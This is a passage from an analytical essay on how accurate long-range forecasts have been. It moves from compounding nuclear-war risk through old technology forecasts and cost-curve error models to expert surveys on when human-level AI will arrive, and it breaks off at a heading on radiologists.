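Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of avoiding war is 99% for one year and 0.99^100, or 36.6%, for a hundred years, so the risk over the century is 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1%, which is far too low.

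The participants in the 25-year study were in between. Their answers were closer to the formula than to simple addition, but those who began with a five-year probability of 10% or more usually raised it too little for the longer periods. By the formula, a 20% chance in five years becomes 36% in ten and 67% in 25.

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table compares their average answers with what the formula gives if the ten-year answer is correct and the yearly risk is constant.

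| Years ahead | Specialists' answer | Formula | Generalists' answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The specialists' answers stay close to the formula, while the generalists' rise much too slowly. Part of the generalists' gap may come from averaging people who disagreed widely, since the formula applies to each person and not to the average. The formula also assumes a constant risk, which may not hold. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years should give it a 41% chance within 25 if the yearly chance never changes, but a higher chance if each year's research makes success more likely the next year.

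### From slow politics to AI

Kokotajlo argues that the habits of good forecasters probably help with AI too, because people who were accurate about one kind of political question tended to be accurate about others. He also warns that the tournament does not directly show whether anyone can predict advanced AI. Superforecasters have since underestimated AI progress on several measures.

The questions in the 25-year study are even less like forecasts about AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose events that happened in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. A forecaster in 1988 could work out a base rate from how many of the countries that had tried to build a nuclear bomb had succeeded, but there are no earlier human-level AIs from which to work one out. The nuclear question also had a clear resolution criterion, which forecasts of human-level AI usually lack. The computing power available for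 AI has grown many times over within single decades, so it is not a slow variable.

The contrast between nuclear weapons and borders may be more useful. Engineers understand what it takes to produce more processing power, as they do with nuclear weapons. Whether schools or hospitals adopt a machine depends on the decisions of many people, as borders do. Moravec's success in predicting processor speed and Kurzweil's failures in predicting daily life fit this pattern, though two forecasters are too few to establish it.

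The forecasts of nuclear war show why a good record can mislead when the event has never happened. The specialists had given war lower probabilities over 10 and 25 years than the generalists had. Because no war came, the specialists scored better, averaging 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If a war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. Likewise, people who think the singularity very unlikely will have the best scores in every year that it does not happen, whether or not they understand AI. For such events the researchers recommend a logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving almost no chance to something that then happens.

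## Technology forecasts checked after the fact, and how error grows with time

Tetlock's forecasters answered questions about politics, economics and war. Other researchers have counted how many old technology forecasts came true. The success rates they found for forecasts made more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted. Researchers who ask only how fast a product's cost will fall have had more consistent results, and they can also estimate how far off a forecast is likely to be.

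### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to rate each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

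About 45% of the forecasts passed. The four best were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defence. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

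Albright's explanation is that computing and communication already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped the trends continue. The economist John Kay thinks that projecting the 1966 pace of change forward would have overestimated progress in materials, transport, medicine and daily life, and underestimated it only in electronics. Some forecasts were wrong because people did not want the technology. Kay writes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible, "but we don't want them".

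Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities for single items, but they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers a minimum probability for each item from the book's next list, which contains 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the hundred items were all likelier than these, each had a probability above 83%. Someone who gives 83% to a hundred events, of which 45 happen, has a Brier score of 0.39, worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time.

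Muehlhauser concludes that the book's forecasts were hugely overconfident. He allows that he may have misread them, since the book also says it does not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. But a list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything other than predictions.

### Getting the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test of timing, in which a forecast succeeded only if the error was within 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed this test, compared with 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though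 the rule allowed them a wider margin in years.

Fye and colleagues compared nine features of the forecasts, such as the type of technology and publication. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, while expert-based methods produced the most forecasts of events that happened at all. Fye and colleagues infer that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

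Quantitative methods may do better partly because forecasters use them on easier subjects. Forecasters can extend a trend only where one exists, and subjects with clear trends may be easier to predict by any method. Researchers would have to assign methods to questions at random to separate the effect of the method from that of the subject.

Fye and colleagues also found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as later. The early AI researchers, by contrast, nearly always expected human-level AI too soon. Kahn and Wiener's list does not show whether they also tended to expect innovations too soon, because every item had the same deadline. It shows which innovations failed to arrive by 2000, but not which ones arrived much sooner than they expected.

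Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, worked on the same problem for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an earlier project had checked 310 forecasts. In 2012 Mullins's team extracted 2,279 from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess. But the team could not build a model that used a forecast's features to predict whether it would be accurate.

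*The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper, quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess". Such comparisons mean little here, because a random date has to come from some range of years, and the guesser's score depends on how wide a range the researcher chooses. Open Philanthropy finds the random models in this line of work unconvincing.

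Open Philanthropy nevertheless commissioned a follow-up from Mullins that covered only long-range forecasts, which she completed in 2018. She registered her plan in advance, but her study treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in about a given year. This method can count a correct forecast as wrong. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world would have more than five billion people in 2000 would have been correct, but the method would count it as 13 years off because the population passed five billion in 1987. Open Philanthropy advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, though it thinks other researchers could judge the same forecasts by better methods.

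### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about warfare in 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, an Army study and a thriller by a former intelligence officer. About two years before 2020, ten senior Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields.

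Judges counted a statement as true if any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, where 1 is entirely true. The 38 statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65.

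The gap is similar to the one Albright found. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 230 tries, or once in 30 if a statement needs more than half credit to count as correct. These odds hold only if the statements are independent, but several concern the same kinds of drone and missile.

Kott and Perconti ignored whether armies had adopted a technology, because that depends on whether a war creates the need. This makes sense for planning research, but it is easier to predict correctly that a technology will exist somewhere than that people will use it. Some of the forecasts were easier still. One, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, though the US Air Force had already put a stealthy one into service in the early 1990s.

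### Why the success rates disagree

Kott and Perconti also cite a 1981 exercise on mental health care, in which forecasters expected nine developments to happen by 2011 and nine others not to. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in twenty tries.

| Study | Years ahead | A forecast succeeded if | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | More than 10 | The event came close to the stated year | 14% |
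| Albright | Up to 33 | Eight judges rated it good or better on average | About 45% |
| Mental health exercise | 30 | The development happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | A working system existed, with partial credit | 76% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | It earned at least half credit | 81% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Research in that direction was active and making progress | 89% |

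Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so their forecasts looked the least far ahead of any in the table. If distance in time were the main reason for the differences, their forecasts should have done best.

Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the test. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast was wrong as stated. It would still count as a success under Fye and colleagues' rule, which allows a 28-year forecast to be off by more than eight years. The predicted level was 3% too high, but the predicted rise since 1972 was about a quarter too large.

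The last row of the table uses the loosest test. Kott and Perconti counted 72 of the 81 statements as correct because they pointed to a promising research direction. By that standard, a forecast that fusion power would be common by 2020 could count as correct, since fusion research is advancing.

Who judges the forecasts also matters. The futurist who writes the blog Hinesight rated his own and his colleagues' forecasts about 67% accurate, and Kurzweil scored himself about twice as high as volunteers did. Albright's judges had no part in the forecasts they rated. Kott and Perconti's judges had not written the forecasts either, but they were technical leaders in the Army. When these judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable.

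These rates don't measure what forecasters missed. A list of forecasts can be 80% right and still leave out the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, since a country can lose a war to a weapon nobody predicted.

### Why the old forecasts teach so little

Most of the problems that Open Philanthropy found lie in the forecasts themselves, so more careful judging would not remove them.

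Some forecasts are too vague to say when they came true. In 1964 a group of forecasters expected a central data store with "wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks, and later the internet, grew so steadily that the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Other forecasts, like the 1980 prediction about cities with more than a million people, are precise but hard to check because data is lacking.

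Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. They wrote "possibly" or "likely", words that readers interpret in very different ways. Kott and Perconti changed statements that a technology might be available if certain research succeeded into statements that it would be available. They had to make some change like this to score the forecasts, but the reworded statements no longer show how confident the forecasters were.

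Most of the old forecasts have no baseline either. The computer forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list may therefore have scored 80% partly because they were obvious.

Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. Most of the exercises that Open Philanthropy examined had no concrete plan for checking the results, and it found no sign that the organisers or funders of even the best-known ones ever checked them. Few exercises had several people or methods competing on the same questions. Some forecasters may also have had aims other than accuracy. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that accuracy is desirable but not necessarily required for a forecast to succeed. That standard is reasonable for a planning exercise, but meeting it is no reason to trust a forecast's dates.

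### Extending a cost curve

Cost forecasts avoid many of these difficulties, because anyone can compare a predicted price with a recorded one. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting. For each past year, they fitted each formula only to the data up to that year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

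Wright's law did best of the formulas, with Moore's law close behind. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

They performed so similarly because production also tended to grow exponentially. Suppose that cost falls and total production rises as

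cost = *B*e^(−*at*) and production = *C*e^(*gt*)

where *t* is time in years, *a* and *g* are the two rates, and *B* and *C* are the starting values. Eliminating *t* gives

cost = *B* × (production / *C*)^(−*a*/*g*)

which is Wright's law. As long as production doubles at regular intervals, a forecaster cannot tell the two laws apart. If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would predict no change. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

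Other technologies followed the same kind of curve as computing, but more slowly. Nagy and colleagues also point to evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which gives some support to Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself was rising. They therefore think Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over shorter periods.

### How the error grows

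Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

Here *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling. The shock *n* is that year's random departure from the average, and it follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. If *K* is 0.15, the change in cost in a typical year differs from the average by about 15 percentage points. This process is a random walk with drift. A shock is not reversed later, so next year's cost starts from where this year's ended.

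The forecaster does not know *μ*, so they average the last *m* yearly changes and assume this average will continue for *τ* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways.

- **New shocks arrive.** Each has variance *K*², so *τ* independent shocks add up to a variance of *K*²*τ*.
- **The estimated drift is wrong.** An average of *m* changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster multiplies that average by *τ*, which multiplies its variance by *τ*², giving *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

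Together these give

error variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Most of the error in short forecasts comes from new shocks. Error in the estimated drift contributes equally when the forecast horizon *τ* equals *m*, the number of years of data, and contributes more at longer horizons. For a forecaster with twenty years of data looking fifty years ahead, the main risk is that those twenty years were atypical.

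To turn the variance into a range of costs, take its square root, multiply by 1.96 for a 95% band, and undo the logarithm:

band factor = e^(1.96 × *K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*))

With *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 20, the factor for one year ahead is 1.35, so 19 times out of 20 the actual cost should lie between the forecast divided by 1.35 and the forecast multiplied by 1.35. For ten years ahead, the square root is √15, or about 3.9, and the factor is 3.1.

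Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only the five most recent yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks tend to persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress often leads to another. They therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year, and a share of 0.63 matched the errors well. The table shows the effect on the band, again with *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 20.

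| Years ahead | Band factor, independent shocks | Band factor, shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 9.1 | 20 |

Even the larger figures may be too small for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but a forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones would. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although few technologies had enough data to test this.

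Experts have not necessarily done better than formulas. Farmer and Lafond mention that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. They recommend using expert forecasts alongside formulas, because experts may know about causes that do not yet show in prices, while a formula's errors are easier to measure.

### Which technology questions have been predictable

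The formula also helps to explain why forecasts about computing have done so well. Forecasts are more reliable when the trend moves fast compared with its random shocks. Farmer and Lafond's figures are a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15 for solar panels, and a drift of −0.50 and a *K* of 0.24 for transistors. The table applies these to a ten-year forecast from twenty years of data, with shocks that carry over.

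| | Solar panels | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost after ten years | 37% of today's | 0.7% of today's |
| Band factor | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Cost at the top of the band | 169% of today's | 8% of today's |
| Time to make up that shortfall at the usual pace | About 15 years | About 5 years |

The forecast range for transistors is wider, but their cost falls so fast that even after a decade of slow progress they would be more than ten times cheaper. A forecaster in 1967 could therefore have said with confidence that computing would become much cheaper and more businesses would use it. Forecasts of when transistors will reach a given price are also more accurate, to within about five years, while those for solar panels could be off by fifteen.

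Performance can follow a predictable trend too, if people measure it consistently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. Their forecast looked only two years ahead, so it was much easier than Simon's ten-year prediction of 1957. Simon also had no series of ratings to extend. Forecasters of human-level AI have none either, because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress towards it.

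Forecasts of whether a device will exist have a mixed record, with more success for devices that handle information than for those that move or destroy things. The evidence of success is weakest for forecasts of how devices will be used and when they will arrive. A cost curve can show when an automated shop would become cheap enough to run, but not whether customers would want to use it.

By contrast, Kott and Perconti cite a finding by TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, that its ten-year forecasts typically varied by up to three years in one direction and one year in the other. TechCast asks experts when each technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. If outsiders confirmed the finding, it would be strong evidence that adoption dates are predictable. So far the figure comes from the project's own checks, which seem to have relied on experts' opinions of whether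 a technology had reached 30%.

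## AI arrival dates collected and surveyed, 2012–2026

People who want a date for human-level AI have mostly collected experts' published predictions or asked experts for new ones, because there is no cost curve to extrapolate.

### The database of 95 dates

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an American organisation concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, which they defined as a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a person's. Many of the other predictions were philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies.

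Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median date in a survey. If a prediction was for a machine slightly below human level or far above it, he used the date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "during this century" meant a range or a deadline. Each survey counted as one entry, so the predictions of the 67 researchers whom Donald Michie questioned in 1972 counted no more than a single journalist's prediction.

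The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100. When two predictions are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in about twenty years. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put it 16 to 25 years after the time of writing. One popular explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but lets them retire before anyone can check the prediction. The pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks human-level AI has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year will always put the even-odds date twenty years ahead, whether in 1960 or 2010. But if that view had been right, the chance of sixty years passing without human-level AI would have been only one in eight. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) acknowledges weak evidence of a tendency to say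 twenty years, but little evidence that a bias causes it.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. They had put AI about as many years away as the other predictions did, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictions suffered from the same errors. However, the database leaves out many early pessimists, because they tended to call AI impossible and so gave no date to record. In a blog post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong notes that no prediction from before the 1990s put AI more than fifty years away.

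Armstrong and Sotala also tested a claim that Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had named the Maes-Garreau law. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) placed AI within five years of the forecaster's estimated death, so the law failed the test. But the test covers only this strict version of the claim. It counts a forty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years as evidence against the law, even though that person will probably live to see it.

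### The mistake about experts

The paper concluded that experts gave much the same dates as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had labelled 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones gave a date 16 to 25 years away.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later found that the labels were wrong. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the "non-expert" group combined experts who had given no reasons for their dates with non-experts who had listened to experts. Sotala (2016), in a reply also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. A misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had produced the false result. He added that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

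AI Impacts did not repeat the analysis with correct labels, but it plotted the predictions made since 2000 by AI researchers, specialists in general AI, futurists and others, and thought that the groups looked fairly different. Such a difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. Even if correct, the original finding would have been only weak evidence against the experts, because non-experts may take their dates from experts.

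Only the claim that expertise makes no difference depends on the labels, and it must be dropped. The dates still disagree by decades, about a third of them still fall 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the lifetime test still fails.

### When experts can be trusted

Armstrong and Sotala had a second reason to doubt the dates, which the correction does not affect. Psychologists including James Shanteau, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had studied which tasks experts perform well. The table shows how some of the conditions they identified apply to predicting when AI will arrive.

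| Experts tend to do well when | Dates for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| They learn quickly whether they were right | Most forecasters wait decades, and many die first |
| They perform the same task repeatedly | The first human-level AI can arrive only once |
| They can break the problem into parts | Possible, but many forecasters have not tried |
| They can analyse the problem objectively | Most rely on their impressions |
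| People expect them to make some errors | Yes |

Feedback matters most, and AI researchers quickly get it on predictions of whether an experiment will work, but not on when the whole field will reach its goal.

A forecaster can improve these conditions by splitting a forecast into parts that other people can check and the forecaster can revise separately. Moravec, for example, split his into an estimate of the brain's computing power, a price for the machine and a trend in hardware. Interim predictions also help, because they can be checked while the forecaster can still learn from them.

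Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", the steady work of many engineers, from "insight", a new idea. People can often predict the results of grind, such as better computer chips, but rarely when an insight will come, which is why mathematicians seldom say when a famous problem will be solved. A forecaster who expects AI as soon as computers match the brain is treating AI as grind, and has to show that it needs no new ideas. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 52% thought general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough.

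### Four surveys of AI researchers

People who expect AI soon may be more likely to publish a date. AI Impacts guessed in 2015 that this bias makes public statements more optimistic by less than a decade. It thought the optimism of people who join the field could account for about two decades. A survey can reduce the first bias by asking researchers who would never have published a date, but it can't reduce the second, because its respondents still chose to work on AI.

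Grace has led four such surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first. The team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. From 2023 the surveys covered six conferences and journals. The latest took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, when Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported them.

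| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The all-tasks question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". This standard is more demanding than that of an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine could carry out most professions as well as a typical person.

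News reports often call the resulting year the median, as if half the researchers had named an earlier date and half a later one. Grace and colleagues calculated it differently:

1. Each researcher gave three points, for example the chance of such a machine within 10, 25 and 50 years.
2. The team fitted a smooth curve through each person's points, to give that person's probability for every year.
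3. They averaged the curves of all the researchers.
4. They read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

Between the first and the latest survey, the expected wait for a machine that can do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years passed between those surveys, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved 12 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, but AI Impacts also widened the pool of researchers, which makes the results slightly harder to compare.

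In 2016 the researchers' predicted date was much further away than the twenty years common in Armstrong and Sotala's database. By the end of 2024 it was 16 to 25 years away. The prediction could still be right, since a correct forecast made twenty years in advance would also fall in that range.

### One question, two answers

The last column of the table comes from a question about "full automation of labor", which is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, and the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. Instead it was later, by 77 years in the 2016 survey, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between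 the two groups are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by noting that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question was only about whether people could build the machines. Some respondents may still have considered whether employers would buy them. Others, asked about every occupation, may have thought of the one they considered hardest to automate. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in wording may contribute.

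The 2016 answers about individual jobs contain a similar contradiction. Researchers who had studied in North America as undergraduates expected machines to outperform people at every task in 74 years, but to be able to do an AI researcher's job only in 124 years. Those who had studied in Asia gave 30 and 109 years. The estimates conflict because "every task" includes AI research.

A subtler difference in wording also changed the predicted dates. Half the researchers estimated the probability for given years, and the other half estimated the years for given probabilities. Both versions ask for the same information, but in 2016 the researchers who gave years expected a wait about 29% shorter than those who gave probabilities, after adjusting for factors such as region and seniority. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version produces better forecasts, so they averaged the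 two.

They could do this because the answers were fairly close. The dates for tasks and occupations are too far apart for an average to mean much, so anyone who quotes 2042 should also quote 2098. A looser definition can bring the date much closer still. The Cybernews poll defined general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22% of the researchers said it already existed.

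### How the 2016 milestones turned out

Respondents in 2016 also predicted dates for 32 narrower achievements, and expected 20 of them within ten years. Between 24 and 52 researchers gave estimates for each one. The table shows nine whose predicted dates have passed and one, the Putnam mathematics competition, that machines reached long before its predicted date.

| Milestone | 50% date | Outcome |
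|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Forecast too early, since people still won that year |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About right, since the program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Forecast too early, since a fast research robot of 2022 folded only 30 to 40 garments an hour |
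| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 2022 | Disputed, since AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 but did not clearly beat the very best |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | About right |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Forecast about three years too late |
| Assemble any LEGO set with an ordinary robot | 2024 | Forecast too early |
| Outplay professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Forecast about five years too late, judged by the 57 games that researchers normally use |
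| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | Forecast about three years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Forecast about 24 years too late |

If researchers are well calibrated, about half of their milestones should arrive by the 50% date. Of the nine whose dates have passed, five arrived by then, three did not and one is disputed, which is close to half. But nine is a small sample, and these milestones are among the easier ones to judge. There is no agreed way to measure another of the milestones, a telephone banking service that annoys customers no more than human staff do.

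Machines learned to write, program and do mathematics sooner than the researchers expected, but learned to handle clothes and plastic bricks later. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program could write a good school essay, but the essay came first. These errors again fit Moravec's paradox, although it was well known in the field by 2016.

The largest error was in the forecast for the Putnam competition. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human entrant scored 90. Counting only forecasts whose dates have passed would leave this error out until 2050.

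It is too early to judge the researchers' forecast for the all-tasks machine. They gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the fact that it hasn't arrived is almost no evidence for or against their 50% date.

### What a single date hides

If the average probability is 50% by 2042, every researcher might have said 50%, or half might have said 90% and the other half 10%. In the second case, no researcher holds the average view, and a government that prepares for 2042 is preparing for a date that both halves consider unlikely to be right.

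AI researchers disagree widely about when AI will arrive. In 2016, those who had studied in China put a 50% chance on its arrival within 28 years, while those who had studied in the United States put the same chance on 76 years. The researchers' seniority and number of citations did not predict their answers. This suggests that more experience did not make their forecasts more accurate, though it is also possible that nobody yet had the relevant experience.

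The move from 2061 to 2042 shows that researchers' opinions changed, perhaps for good reasons, such as the unexpected progress in writing and programming. But until the event happens or the date passes, the surveys can't show whether the new date is closer to the truth. The latest answers were also 21 months old when they were published, a long time in a field where the expected date had recently moved by 12 years in little more than a year.

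### The case for asking anyway

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Her main argument for collecting them is that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about its future. She thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated ones.

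Grace and colleagues add that AI performance in areas such as game-playing and computer vision has followed regular trends, which researchers may be able to extend. Averaging many forecasts is also usually more accurate than picking one forecaster at random, but it can cancel out only the errors that forecasters do not share. In 2016 the researchers as a group overestimated progress in robotics and underestimated progress in programs that write, and averaging would not have corrected these errors.

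Critics of these surveys worry most about nonresponse bias. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because its response rate was 15%, and researchers unconcerned about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. It also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. These are good reasons to think the bias is small, but they cannot rule it out when 90% of those invited in 2024 did not reply.

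The known gaps in the sample suggest that a complete survey would, if anything, give earlier dates. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia expected the all-tasks machine sooner than others did, and were less likely to respond. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, among 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they have more to gain if investors expect rapid progress.

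The respondents also have little reason to be accurate. AI Impacts has paid people $50 to complete the survey, whether or not their forecasts are right, and keeps the answers confidential, so nobody's reputation depends on them. The volunteers in Tetlock's tournament, by contrast, received scores and could compare themselves with others.

Skill at building AI does not guarantee skill at predicting it. A third of the researchers asked in 2016 said they had thought little or very little about when such machines would arrive, and only 8% had thought about it a great deal. One remedy is to survey good forecasters alongside the specialists, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) does. Another is to ask for more near-term forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave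 at least even odds to several achievements by 2028, including a program that builds a payment-processing website from scratch and one that writes a song listeners cannot distinguish from a popular musician's new work.

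## Jobs and professions: forecasts of 2013–2016 checked a decade later

In surveys, AI researchers estimate when machines could do every job. Between 2013 and 2016, other forecasters made predictions about particular jobs, or about the job market over the next decade or so, and most of their deadlines have now passed. The best-known predictions were about radiologists, the share of American jobs machines could take over, whether machines would destroy more jobs than they created, and driverless taxis.

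### Radiologists

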